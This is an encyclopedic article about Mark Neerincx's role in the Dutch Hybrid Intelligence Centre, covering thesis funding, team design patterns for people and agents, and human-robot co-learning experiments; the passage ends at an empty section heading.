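# Mark Neerincx and the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre

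## The Centre, its doctoral projects and Neerincx's part in them

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence that works with people instead of replacing them. It began in 2019, runs for ten years and has a budget of about €20 million. Six universities founded it, led by Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Mark Neerincx is a professor at one of the six, Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and a scientist at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. He helped write the Centre's research agenda, and he has supervised doctoral work at Delft on the kind of teamwork between people and machines that the agenda calls for. The Centre did not pay for one of the theses he supervised, and the title pages of two others give no indication that it paid for them.

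### What hybrid intelligence means

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's abilities instead of replacing them, and that reaches goals neither people nor machines could reach alone. The second condition is harder to meet, since a program that only does a clerk's job faster would fail it.

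The machine part of the combination is usually an agent, a software system or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. People and agents form a human-agent team only when they depend on each other to complete a shared task, not when a person simply uses the agent as a tool.

The case for such teams rests partly on the complementary weaknesses of people and AI systems. People handle probabilities badly, favour the short term and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Akata and colleagues describe AI systems as matching or beating experts in a very narrow range and lacking common sense outside it, so users who overestimate that range may use them where they fail. That description was fair in 2020, but general-purpose language models have since made it much less so, which weakens this part of the case. Bart Verheij of Groningen, one of the agenda's co-authors,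 already considered these models a game changer in the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023). The agenda's other concerns, about who answers for a decision and whether anyone can follow the reasoning behind it, do not depend on AI systems being narrow.

Akata and colleagues split the problem into four research lines. The first, collaborative hybrid intelligence, concerns how to develop AI systems that work in synergy with humans. Computer scientists already knew a good deal about dividing tasks among software agents, but many of those results may not apply to teams of people and agents, because people react differently to the unexpected and will not always take orders from a machine. An agent in such a team also needs some theory of mind, a model of what its partners believe and want. Sometimes it needs a second-order model, such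 as "she thinks that I plan to go right". Frank van Harmelen, the VU computer scientist who leads the Centre, cites work from 2013 in which second-order reasoning helped in competitive, cooperative and mixed situations (van Harmelen, in *Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of slides).

Adaptive hybrid intelligence is about how these systems can learn from, and adapt to, humans and their environment. An agent that can change its behaviour can become less safe, so designers have to limit what it may learn. They also have to keep track of the changes, or nobody will be able to reconstruct why the agent made a past decision. In one early experiment, Verma and Acar compared three ways of teaching an agent to cooperate in a game called Space Canons. The agent that learned from human rewards for cooperation did best, followed by the one that learned from examples of human cooperation, and then the one that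 learned from the game score alone. Van Harmelen's slides summarising the experiment give only this ranking, with no effect sizes.

The responsible line is about how to make sure that systems behave ethically and responsibly, and it has two parts. "Ethics in design" concerns the developers, who have to consider ethical, legal and societal issues in their work and then find a way to verify the result. "Ethics by design" concerns systems that can reason about the consequences of their own actions. Akata and colleagues regard the second as more controversial. One approach they discuss is to let users tell a system their norms and values while it is running, on the grounds that the right way to support a person depends heavily on context.

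The explainable research line covers how AI systems and humans can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies. In everyday explanations, people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes out of a long chain, and fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes. Verheij and the doctoral student Cor Steging found a case that showed why explanation is needed. They generated data from a rule of Dutch tort law, which governs compensation for damage, and trained a machine-learning model on it. The model mostly gave the right answers, so its score alone would not have shown that it had failed to discover the structure of the rule, as the University of Groningen reported.

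One of the agenda's scenarios combines the four lines. A teenager with leukaemia has several long stays in hospital, where a robot dog works with a large medical team to answer the patient's questions. The dog answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule itself, and passes harder medical questions to a member of staff it chooses by discipline, knowledge and rapport with the patient (collaboration). It also remembers what it has explained before and follows the teenager's mood (adaptation), and it explains the medical terms that come up (explanation). Responsibility is less explicit, and lies mostly in leaving complex medical questions to people with the standing to answer them. The scenario leaves open another question of responsibility, which is whether a teenager wants a robot dog that tells the doctors about moods. Researchers had tested early implementations by 2020, but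 Akata and colleagues offer the scenario as a preliminary picture of what future systems may look like.

Surgeons at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam bought a robotic microscope with a 3D arm, voice recognition and instrument tracking, and in 2020 the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called its possibilities endless. By 2022 he had used it, and van Harmelen quotes his verdict: "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it." The microscope could not recognize the surgeon's plan or work out what it should do next. By the agenda's standards, it was a capable tool but a poor teammate. The Centre took on microsurgery as one of its case studies.

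### Money, partners and people

The Centre's money comes from the Gravitation programme, through which the Dutch education ministry funds consortia of leading researchers for ten years. NWO, the Dutch research council, selects the consortia. The University of Groningen announced the award on 30 August 2019 as nearly €20 million (*Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence*, 2019). Three days later, Delft Design for Values put it at €19.0 million, out of some €113 million for six programmes (*DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes*, 2019). Later accounts mostly round the figure to €20 million. The kick-off meeting was in December 2019, on the 2nd according to TU Delft.

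Van Harmelen was the main applicant, and the Centre has its headquarters on the VU campus. The other founding universities are the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, so some descriptions of the Centre count six universities and others seven. Leiden University also lists several research networks as partners, including the Dutch Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence and the European confederation CLAIRE.

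Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate) do most of the research. Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* gives the early plan as more than 50 of them over the ten years. The Centre has since exceeded that number. Van Harmelen's undated slides, from about the halfway point, list a first cohort of 30 for 2020–2023, a second of 20 for 2023–2026, and 25 more "about to be hired" for 2025–2028. If the third round went as planned, the total is 75, alongside some 50 faculty members. In December 2023 the first doctoral students had nearly finished their research, and recruitment for the second cohort had begun earlier that year.

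The Centre also started a conference, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI). It was first held in Amsterdam in 2022, then in Munich and Malmö. VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* named Pisa as the next venue, and TU Delft lists the HHAI 2025 proceedings as those of the fourth conference. Several papers from Neerincx's group appeared at HHAI. But van Harmelen's team set up the conference to foster international collaboration well beyond the Centre's own staff, so a paper there is not evidence that the Centre funded the research.

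### Neerincx's two posts and his place in the Centre

TNO's *Mark Neerincx* lists him as principal scientist at TNO and professor of human-centred computing at TU Delft. His stated research interest is close to the Centre's. He wants AI that can reason about its own reasoning and learning, fits the needs of individuals and groups, and keeps learning together with people over the long term. The applications he has in mind include healthcare, safety, security and defence teams.

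TNO does applied research and can fund doctoral students itself, so a Delft thesis under Neerincx may have no connection to the university's grants. His TNO post also lets him work with students at other universities. The title page of van Stijn's VU master's thesis, *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (2021), lists Annette ten Teije for the VU and Neerincx for TNO, and does not mention Delft. Ten Teije, a VU computer scientist, also co-wrote a 2021 plan with Neerincx and sat on the committee for one of his doctoral students.

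Neither of his two posts is in the Centre. When the award came through in 2019, Delft Design for Values named only one Delft co-applicant for hybrid intelligence, Catholijn Jonker, professor of interactive intelligence. In *Research Projects & Programmes*, Jonker describes herself as one of the Centre's co-principal investigators and a member of its executive board, and Leiden University lists her as the programme's contact. None of these sources lists Neerincx as a board member, the leader of a research line or the holder of any other formal position. This is weak evidence that he had none, because one would not expect a short profile on an employer's website to list every committee membership, and he may well be among the 50 faculty members whom van Harmelen counts without naming. The sources do show that Jonker, not Neerincx, represented Delft in the Centre's leadership.

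Neerincx co-wrote the 2020 agenda with 25 others. Seven of the 26 authors gave Delft as their affiliation. The names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he wrote. Akata and colleagues cite a 2019 study that he wrote with Mike Ligthart, Koen Hindriks and others, on how a robot and a child get acquainted, as an example of reusable patterns in the way people and machines interact. Ligthart's group identified five interaction patterns for that first phase and evaluated them with 75 children aged 8 to 11. Some of the robot's behaviours worked substantially better than others. Neerincx also used the idea of reusable patterns in much of his later work.

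He returned to it at the first HHAI conference, in Amsterdam in June 2022. A workshop there on the human-centred design of hybrid intelligence brought together AI researchers and a few practitioners, including a firefighter, to work out designs for four situations, from emergency response to emotional support for children. Van Zoelen's resulting paper, *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, appeared at HHAI 2023 with Neerincx among the co-authors, who thank the participants and name no funder. Neerincx also co-authored two papers from Ruben Verhagen's doctoral research, which appeared at HHAI 2024 and 2025.

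### Who paid for the Delft theses

Supervising doctoral theses is Neerincx's most substantial role on record in this field, but it is also where it is easiest to give the Centre too much credit. A Dutch doctoral thesis has one or more promotors, the professors formally responsible for it, and usually a copromotor who shares the supervision. A committee then examines it. These roles don't show who paid for the research. Three of the theses below are numbered in the dissertation series of SIKS, the Dutch research school for information and knowledge systems, but this doesn't show who paid either, since the series includes work on subjects as varied as fruit supply and file formats. The best evidence is a funding statement, which for the Centre means one that cites NWO grant 024.004.022.

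Five Delft projects are close enough to the Centre's subject that their connection to it needs clarifying. Van Zoelen, in *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, studied how people and machines adapt to each other over time. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, designed conversations through which a health-support system can find out why a user does not follow its advice. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, studied how an agent should judge the trustworthiness of its human partner, the reverse of the usual question about trust. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, studied what agents should disclose and explain to their teammates. Tajaddini, Brinkman and colleagues (2021), in the three-page *A Design Pattern Language for Hybrid Intelligent Teams*, set out a plan for a common language of design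 patterns.

| Project | Supervisors | Defence | Funder | Neerincx's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Zoelen: co-learning | Promotors Neerincx and David Abbink; external adviser K. van den Bosch (TNO) | 24 November 2025 | TNO | Promotor |
| Chen: alignment dialogues | Promotors Jonker and Dirk Heylen (Twente); copromotors Myrthe Tielman and Birna van Riemsdijk (Twente) | 9 March 2026 | The Centre, grant 024.004.022 | Reserve committee member |
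| Centeio Jorge: artificial trust | Promotors Jonker and Neerincx; copromotor Tielman | 1 April 2026 | Not established; project belonged to Delft's AI\*MAN lab | Promotor, apparently from a late stage |
| Verhagen: transparency and explanation | Promotor Neerincx; copromotor Tielman | 2 April 2026 | Not established | Promotor |
| Tajaddini and colleagues: pattern language | Not established | Not established | Not established | Co-author of the 2021 plan |

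Chen's project is the only one of the five with documented funding from the Centre, but Neerincx had the least to do with it, since a reserve member only stands in if another examiner drops out. Two supervisors came from Delft and two from Twente, which shows how the Centre worked across universities. Van Riemsdijk, who had moved from Delft to Twente, co-authored the 2020 agenda. Chen's topic is also close to that agenda, since the dialogues let users tell a system about their reasons and values while it is running.

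Neerincx was promotor of van Zoelen's thesis on learning between people and machines, a subject central to the adaptive line, and ten Teije of the VU sat on the committee. But van Zoelen describes the research as a collaboration between TNO and TU Delft, funded by TNO under its own contract. The Centre therefore cannot claim the thesis as its own, although they share an interest and some of the same people.

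It is less clear who funded the two theses from April 2026. Centeio Jorge writes in the acknowledgements that the PhD was part of AI\*MAN, a laboratory for research on human-AI teamwork within TU Delft's own AI initiative. Jonker lists AI\*MAN and the Hybrid Intelligence programme as separate projects, and mentions supervising one doctoral candidate in the lab. Verhagen names no funder on the title page or in the acknowledgements, but recalls starting on the same day and on the same project as Centeio Jorge. Delft's AI-lab scheme most likely paid for both PhDs, but neither Centeio Jorge nor Verhagen states this, and belonging to a lab doesn't establish who funded the work, so the table leaves the funding source open.

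Neerincx's share in these two theses also differed greatly, although both list him as promotor. Centeio Jorge thanks Jonker and Tielman as supervisors and calls Neerincx "my most recent promotor", who read the work, asked questions and helped with ethical problems in collaborations. He co-wrote none of the papers in that thesis, but all seven in Verhagen's. Verhagen started during the pandemic with a topic, transparent and traceable AI that works with people, but no setting, hardware, software or end users. Verhagen credits Neerincx with monthly advice that often shifted the emphasis of a study, and with a push towards robots as teammates. Verhagen's is probably the thesis that best represents Neerincx's own line of research at Delft in these years.

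Tajaddini's project looks the most like a Centre project with Neerincx as a supervisor. It was explicitly about hybrid intelligence, involved both Delft and the VU, and drew its idea of a design pattern partly from the 2020 agenda. But the 2021 plan has no funding statement, and co-authors are not necessarily supervisors. It is also unclear whether the plan led to a thesis.

The table does not list all of the Centre's doctoral projects with a Delft connection. Students in a programme like this often have supervisors at one university and take their degree at another. Michiel van der Meer, for instance, appears under the Hybrid Intelligence project on a Delft supervisor's page, TU Delft's *To Prospective Students*, but received a doctorate from Leiden. Other members of the first cohort may also be missing, and the table is even less complete for later cohorts. Recruitment for the second cohort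 began only in 2023, and on the usual four-year Dutch contract most of its members would defend in 2027 or later. Neerincx may therefore be supervising students funded by the Centre's grant who have not yet finished their theses.

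## Design patterns and frameworks for human-agent teams

Much of Neerincx's work on hybrid intelligence involves designing who does what in a team of people and agents, usually before anyone has built the agents. Its basic unit is the team design pattern, a reusable description of how people and agents divide and coordinate a type of task.

### What a team design pattern records

The idea of design patterns comes from architecture. In the 1970s Christopher Alexander noticed that common building problems tend to have similar solutions. An upstairs bathroom, for example, always needs a strong enough floor, pipes and safe wiring. Alexander proposed writing down the core of each solution and leaving the details to the designer. In 2018 Neerincx and Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO co-wrote a paper on design patterns for human-agent teams. Van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson published a notation for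 such teams in 2019.

The notation combines a picture with text. The picture shows each actor, human or machine, holding blocks that stand for tasks. Direct tasks bring the team closer to its goal, while indirect ones, such as watching for trouble, only help it work well. If the division of work changes, the picture gets another frame, and an arrow can show which actor starts the change. In 2020 Jasper van der Waa, Neerincx, Jonker and others adapted the notation to moral decisions. They added a colour for tasks that need moral judgement, and a heart whose size shows how much moral capacity an actor has.

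Van Stijn illustrates these patterns with a blind man, Jason, whose robot guide dog is taking him to the doctor. They have to turn right at a junction, but someone cries for help on the left. In the simplest pattern, the dog guides and Jason follows. Nobody has the task of noticing the cry, so the team might walk on. In a fuller pattern, Jason also scans for anything unusual. When he hears the cry, he can start a new frame, in which the dog stands still and he decides whether to change the route. In the most complex pattern, the dog also scans, can start the new frame itself, and advises Jason on how urgent the cry is. Drawing the patterns side by side makes designers choose between them deliberately.

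### A plan for a common language

Tajaddini and colleagues wanted a shared collection of such patterns because hybrid intelligence draws on many disciplines, or "tribes", that describe their work in different terms. This makes it hard for other groups and later projects to use a group's results. With a shared collection, designers could start from what had already worked.

Most pattern collections list patterns the way a dictionary lists words. The 2021 plan also called for a grammar, meaning formal rules for combining patterns and breaking broad ones down into more detailed ones. The candidates ranged from context-free grammars, which are used to define programming languages, to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures compose. With such rules, software could check a design for errors or search the collection for a pattern that fits.

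The plan also proposed ways to test the language. Researchers would build a pattern into a concrete system, or simulate it, and see whether the system behaved as the pattern described. They would check how many useful scenarios the language could express. Most importantly, they would test whether researchers and engineers could find, understand and compare patterns, and reliably turn them into solutions to their own problems. The plan includes no results from these tests.

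The project's outcome is unclear. A TU Delft wiki page describes a pattern-language project within "a Dutch research programme on Hybrid Intelligence" and links to the 2021 plan. The page ties the project more closely to the Centre but doesn't cite a grant. The project was to begin with two review papers, one on existing patterns and one on ways to formalise them, but it isn't established that either appeared. Tajaddini co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper, which adds to the vocabulary but has no grammar. In 2025, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, by Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, still called for a library of team design patterns, so the common language had probably not caught on by then.

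### Three patterns from a workshop

Participants in the 2022 workshop in Amsterdam started with concrete cases and then looked for patterns. Four groups of about six people each took one case: a factory fire, an inexperienced technician repairing a mobile phone, the monitoring of wildlife over several years, and a social robot that supports children in therapy.

Each case began with a three-minute pitch. The group then listed everyone with a stake in the system and turned them into characters with names, ages, hobbies, goals and values. They then mapped the system with paper, markers and printed figures to show who passes information to whom and who might learn from it. They worked out what the AI had to do, presented their maps for feedback, and revised them while considering good and bad effects on the people involved. In online meetings after the workshop, participants turned the maps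 into more general patterns. Van Zoelen and the other authors brought these to a similar level of detail, and three patterns remained.

| Pattern | Division of work | When to use it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisor, human performer | The AI recommends options; the person chooses and gives feedback | The person must concentrate on other work, or can judge options but not think of enough of them | Phone repair, wildlife |
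| AI performer, human assistant | The AI does the task and asks for help when it needs it; the person decides and hands the task back | The team is short of people and only some decisions need one | Factory fire |
| AI performer, human validator | The AI does the task and reports information without recommending an action; the person checks and corrects it | There is too much information for a person, or the task needs ethical supervision | All four |

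The factory fire shows how the assistant pattern works. A ground robot explores the building, where people may still be inside, and monitors whether it can cope alone. When it finds a victim, it assesses the person's condition, for example with an infrared camera. If it determines that it can't handle the situation, it alerts a firefighter and sends the information it has. The firefighter takes over communication with the victim, decides what happens next, and then returns the task to the robot. This requires the firefighter's attention only when it is needed, but it depends on the robot detecting when it needs help, and the pattern doesn't specify how. Drones at the same fire follow the validator pattern, in which software interprets their video and a firefighter confirms or discards its findings.

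Van Zoelen and colleagues conclude that the patterns carry over between fields. They aimed for patterns that fit at least two of the four cases, but they name only one, the fire, for the assistant pattern. The validator pattern fits all four, partly because it is so general that almost any supervised system would. Few practitioners attended the workshop, so the groups may have overlooked practical constraints. By 2023, nobody had evaluated the patterns in a working system.

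### Moral decisions in diabetes care

Van Stijn's master's thesis went into more detail on one application, a digital assistant for type 2 diabetes that TNO had begun to develop. From interviews with four experts in lifestyle medicine and digital health, van Stijn identified three moral problems and designed patterns for two of them: bias in the system's predictions and the sharing of patients' data.

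The disease runs a different course in people of Surinamese or Hindu background than in people of European descent, so a model that ignores ethnicity may predict badly for them. Even with ethnicity included, a model can do worse for minorities if the training data contain too few of them. Correcting the bias usually lowers average accuracy, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

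Van Stijn described three ways to organise that decision. In the first, an AI developer can monitor the accuracy and fairness of the predictions and change the model when the balance between them is wrong. In the second, the machine can check its own predictions for each group, alert the developer when it finds a bias and explain why a moral decision is necessary, after which they change the model together. In the third and most autonomous version, the machine corrects itself according to values the developer programmed in advance, and the developer periodically checks whether it has drifted from them.

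"Change the model together" was still vague, so van Stijn split it into four more detailed patterns. In these, the machine recalls earlier fixes, learns from the developer's past choices, simulates the effects of each fix, or suggests a fix for review. This is a small example of the nesting that Tajaddini's grammar was meant to govern. Six more patterns deal with consent to data sharing, ranging from a conversation with a health professional to a system that learns a patient's preferences and suggests a rule when a new kind of sharing comes up.

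To evaluate the patterns, van Stijn sent a questionnaire to 30 researchers and developers at TNO, and 20 responded. They rated four of the bias patterns on a five-point scale. Most thought the patterns would apply outside diabetes care, and five was the most common score, or tied for it, on all four. They were less sure that using a pattern would lead to appropriate moral decisions, and the most common score on that question was a neutral three. Several wrote that this would depend on the implementation, and several objected to leaving such a decision to a single developer. A specialist in law and ethics had so many objections that van Stijn interviewed them instead. This researcher argued that the design should start from the legal requirements, such as European data protection law. Only five people rated the data-sharing patterns, too few for van Stijn to analyse the scores.

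Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues (2021) presented the work on bias in *Team design patterns for moral decisions in hybrid intelligent systems* and concluded that such patterns describe solutions unambiguously. The survey in the thesis supports a weaker claim, since some respondents wanted to know what "standby" and "together" meant. All the respondents worked at TNO, where van Diggelen had helped to create the notation, and they judged finished diagrams instead of using them to design anything.

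### Social skills for a lifestyle coach

In 2025 Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues also used diabetes care as the setting for a broader framework. Their paper, *Social AI for a Healthier Lifestyle*, examines what social abilities an AI system needs to help people with chronic diseases change how they live. Existing health apps have few users and little evidence that they work. The framework is based on the idea that better social support would make people more likely to use them and keep going.

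It has four competencies: supporting activities that are meaningful to the client, giving responsible explanations that the client can act on, engaging the client in reflection, and strengthening the client's network of family, friends and carers. Eleven skills fall under these competencies: aligning with values, building trust, getting consent, being inclusive, informing and empowering, justifying support, offering choices, preserving privacy, being fair, co-learning, and connecting people. Besides consent for data, the system should work out when it needs permission to act on a client's behalf, and from whom.

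The paper covers explanations in the most detail. Suppose the system advises a client to walk more. A contrastive explanation gives the rule that separates this advice from an alternative. For example, the system chose walking over cycling because the client values family activities. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the advice. For example, the system would have suggested cycling if the client also valued friendly competition. With both explanations, the client can see what the advice depended on and how to correct it. A client who enjoys competition can add that value, which also gives the system more information about the client.

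Neerincx and colleagues then add material meant to motivate. The system might say that half an hour of walking a day helps the body use insulin, recall a pleasant Sunday walk with the grandchildren, and suggest starting with one walk a week. They acknowledge that these additions don't explain how the AI works. Because the message mixes explanation with persuasion, a client might find it convincing without understanding the advice any better. Offering cycling as an equally good choice reduces this risk somewhat, because the client can decline the walk and still exercise.

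Counterfactuals also carry a privacy risk. The system finds them in other clients' data, so someone who collects enough of them could work out private facts about those clients. The proposed remedy is k-anonymity, which makes each counterfactual general enough that an attacker cannot tell at least *k* people apart. A larger *k* protects people better but makes the explanation vaguer. Clients from groups with little data may also get worse explanations. To detect this, designers can simulate explanations for many clients and give a counterfactual a higher score if it changes the advice by altering few values in the client's data and resembles common cases in which the AI performs well.

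The framework is a design proposal with no demonstrated effect on health. The whole system was still under development in 2025, and Neerincx and colleagues left its evaluation to future work. They cite a test in which users found an empathetic chatbot more usable than a neutral one, but this does not show that the chatbot improves diabetes control.

### Teammates or tools

The patterns and the framework both treat the machine as a partner. *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument for doing so. Neerincx was the fifth of its seven authors, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work. Like the Centre's agenda, the paper treats people and AI systems as complementary. It concludes that ranking the two on one scale, or treating one as a substitute for the other, makes little sense. Designers should see them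 as team members and work on how they interact. Some problems also appear only when one looks at the whole system, as when a navigation app saves each driver time but disrupts local traffic.

The paper contains a good counterexample to its own argument. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a person working with a computer could still beat the best computer playing alone, but by 2020 computers outplayed any such team. Peeters and colleagues reply that games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most real work. That reply is now dated, as is the agenda's picture of narrow AI, so designers have to check for each task whether the person still adds anything.

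The case for tools does not depend on who performs better. Its best-known advocate is the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Verhagen and colleagues summarise his human-centred AI as augmenting people's abilities while ensuring human control. Their examples include helmets that show extra information and exoskeletons that add strength. Peeters and colleagues report several arguments for this general approach. AI systems can fail in situations they were not trained for, so people should stay in charge. Giving a system only as much autonomy as its job requires makes it easier to predict and control. There is also a moral argument against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. The peace organisation PAX said of autonomous weapons: "Outsourcing this decision would mean outsourcing morality." The strongest argument is that a machine cannot be held responsible for its actions,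 and calling it a teammate may obscure which people are responsible.

Neither paper replies to Shneiderman directly. Verhagen and colleagues forecast that machines will increasingly act as "full-fledged team members instead of tools", but they decline to endorse one definition over the others. Peeters and colleagues are somewhat closer to Shneiderman's position. They say nobody has to choose a single view, and a human-centred approach suits systems meant to promote well-being. They also require AI systems to be observable, predictable, explainable and open to redirection by others, which would leave people a good deal of control.

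The dispute is therefore partly about words. Verhagen and colleagues say that teamwork requires a machine with some independence and initiative, yet their example of a human-machine team is firefighters operating a robot by remote control, which most people would call a tool. An advocate of tools could also accept the advisor pattern, where the person makes the final choice, and van Zoelen later found in experiments that people direct their machine partners anyway. The disagreement matters in practice when the machine decides whether to involve a person at all. If the robot in the burning factory handles a victim alone when it needs help, no firefighter may find out in time. Until tests show that such a robot can recognise when it needs help, the case for human control is stronger in these situations.

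### What design work can establish

A pattern can make a division of work explicit. A survey or workshop can show whether people from different fields understand the pattern and see uses for it, but not whether a team performs better with one pattern than with another. Verhagen and colleagues define team design patterns as "generic, reusable, and proven solutions", and the three from the workshop are still candidates because they have not yet been proven.

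Their 2025 paper, written within Delft's AI\*MAN lab after a workshop in Leiden, explains why proof is scarce. The field has no agreed requirements for good experiments, no central record of its methods, and only a weak connection to real applications. One review found that researchers had used most test environments only once or twice. The environments ranged from flat grids to virtual reality, which makes the results hard to compare. For instance, one study of trust in machines used a first-person shooter game and another used a two-dimensional rescue task, so a difference between their findings could come from the environment.

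Besides the pattern library, Verhagen and colleagues propose a taxonomy of tasks, standard templates for describing studies, and shared test environments with interchangeable parts. Verhagen had already built a firefighting simulation in which researchers can set the machine's degree of moral agency and choose whether it gives technical explanations, ethical ones or none. But the person is always the supervisor, so researchers cannot yet use the simulation to compare human supervision with other divisions of roles.

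## Experiments on co-learning, explanation and trust

Van Zoelen looked for patterns that arise while a person and a machine work together, unlike team design patterns, which designers draw up in advance. In the thesis, van Zoelen calls such a stable way of working a collaboration pattern. These patterns come from co-adaptation, in which the person and the machine each change their behaviour in response to the other, often without noticing. In co-learning, the partners also have to keep what worked and build on it, which in van Zoelen's account means communicating about it. According to the thesis, co-adaptation happens over seconds to hours, and co-learning over hours to weeks.

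### Robots that adapt to people

Van Zoelen began with a Wizard-of-Oz test, in which a hidden person normally controls the machine. Here the operator had to stand in plain view for technical reasons, but people in a small pilot soon stopped paying attention to the operator. Eighteen students in Eindhoven each crossed a field with a robot on a leash. The team lost a point every second and gained ten for each virtual object it found. Only the robot had information about where the objects were, and only the student could judge the route to the goal. The robot headed for the nearest object when the leash was slack and followed the student when the student pulled it tight.

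The students mostly kept to one way of working for a while and then changed suddenly, for instance when the robot did something unexpected, rather than shifting gradually from leading to following. Van Zoelen saw the same pattern in later experiments. But the robot in this experiment followed fixed rules, so the experiment tested only the human side of co-adaptation.

For the next experiment, van Zoelen, Neerincx and Karel van den Bosch of TNO used a virtual robot that did learn. It used reinforcement learning, working out from rewards which actions to prefer. A person and the robot had to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The person could move only small rocks but could foresee which ones would fall. The robot could also lift or break large rocks, but had no built-in knowledge of how rocks fall.

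The robot chose among three ready-made routines: picking up everything, a more passive routine for large rocks, and breaking rocks. It kept a score for each routine at each of four stages of the task, based on how long the stage took and how much extra harm the victim suffered. All scores started at zero and every result was negative, so an untried routine always scored higher than one the robot had used. It therefore tried all three routines in the first three rounds, then picked whichever scored highest.

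Twenty-four people took part, and the analysis covers 22 of them. They played an easy level five times and then a harder level three times. The harder level had a brown rock that neither partner could lift and that made the rescue impossible if it fell on the victim. Van Zoelen sorted 21 of the players by how they dealt with the robot. Eight never adapted to it, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven steered it by standing on the rocks they wanted it to lift or break.

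The robots that worked with these seven people already used the two large-rock routines more often during the easy level. Van Zoelen suggests that people who understood a routine helped the robot to keep using it, so that the team learned as a whole. That is plausible, but the groups were small and van Zoelen did not test the difference statistically. The causation could also be reversed, since a robot that happened to favour those routines would give its partner more chances to learn how to steer it.

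Players' ratings of how smoothly the collaboration went fell in rounds two and three, when the robot was trying its more confusing routines, and recovered in round four, when it could go back to the one that had worked. This could have happened even if the people had learned nothing. Van Zoelen relied on ratings because the team's performance was hard to track, since players' strategies differed so much and some rounds became impossible to finish.

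In *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024) moved from on-screen experiments to a robot arm that had to hand an object to a person. The person was tracking an asteroid on a screen, needed the object to deflect the asteroid, and had 20 seconds to take the object without looking away. The robot had to learn when to reach out, whether to offer the object palm up or drop it palm down, and when to open its hand.

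Reinforcement learning often needs far more attempts than a person will sit through, so the researchers divided the problem into three smaller ones and gave the robot only seven movements. The person and the robot received the same score for a success, which was higher the more time they had left, and both lost points if they failed.

The researchers had five requirements for co-learning: a shared goal, a similar pace of learning, dependence on each other, a robot that can keep adapting, and partners who can observe each other. Six people each tried the task with the robot, and three of the six pairs met all five requirements. This shows that a physical robot can learn quickly enough to adapt alongside a person, but six people are too few to estimate how often it would.

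### The Collaboration Book

In these experiments the person or the machine often abandoned patterns, including ones that worked. Van Zoelen suspected that this was partly because they had no way to communicate about them. The proposed remedy was the Collaboration Book, a screen on which a person describes a pattern by dragging boxes for actors, objects and places. Each entry has a situation and a list of steps. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pattern that one player labelled "top brown". When a brown rock lies on top of the pile, the person stands still above the pile, and the robot picks up the rock and drops it on the right side of the field.

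Van Zoelen compared teams with and without the Book in a version of the rescue task. Teams with the Book improved more over time, and people rated the collaboration much more positively. The likely reason is that an entry gives the robot information it would otherwise have to infer from rewards. A score at the end of a stage reflects everything both partners did, so it is hard to tell from the score which action helped. An entry specifies the action and the situation in which to use it, and it stays in the Book until the player changes or deletes it.

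The advantage did not last in more complex situations. The task had five easier rounds followed by three harder ones, so players wrote their first entries for one kind of problem and then faced another. An entry helps only when the current situation matches the stored one and the steps still suit it. Players probably had too few rounds left to work out new patterns and record them. The harder rounds may also have been too difficult for either kind of team.

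People also used the Book to give orders, which broke the mutual adaptation that van Zoelen had seen in teams without it. The design encouraged this, because the person wrote the entries and the robot carried them out. A robot that recognises patterns and proposes them itself remained future work. Kim and colleagues collected 209 entries from earlier studies. Their counts imply that every entry gave the robot something to do and that at least 91 gave the person nothing to do, which makes those entries closer to instructions than to patterns of collaboration.

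One of the propositions van Zoelen defended with the thesis is that people like to control their machines as tools, and that a true partnership requires them to accept the machine's superiority in some respects. The order-giving was a failure as co-adaptation, but even with the orders, the Book did well in the easier rounds at producing a team that got better at its job and enjoyed it.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a new team could start with an old team's experience. They used a neural network to sort the 209 entries into five groups by structure and content. They took the most typical entry from the group with the highest rescue rate (42%, compared with about 27% overall) and loaded it into the robot before play began. Teams with this robot rescued the victim in 41.3% of rounds, compared with 25.7% for teams whose robot started without an entry, and they finished 283 seconds sooner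 on average. The gain was largest at the start.

Part of the improvement could be due to differences between the two sets of players being compared. Twenty people playing eight rounds each would account for all 160 rounds in the study, so the 25.7% probably comes from earlier players and not from a randomly assigned group.

None of the 38 entries in the group they chose contained a step for the person. In the two groups where every entry had one, the rescue rates were only 17% and 19%. The robot may have done better when it depended less on its partner, but this doesn't prove that human steps lowered the rescue rate, because people may have written more elaborate entries in harder rounds.

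### Understanding the robot without doing better

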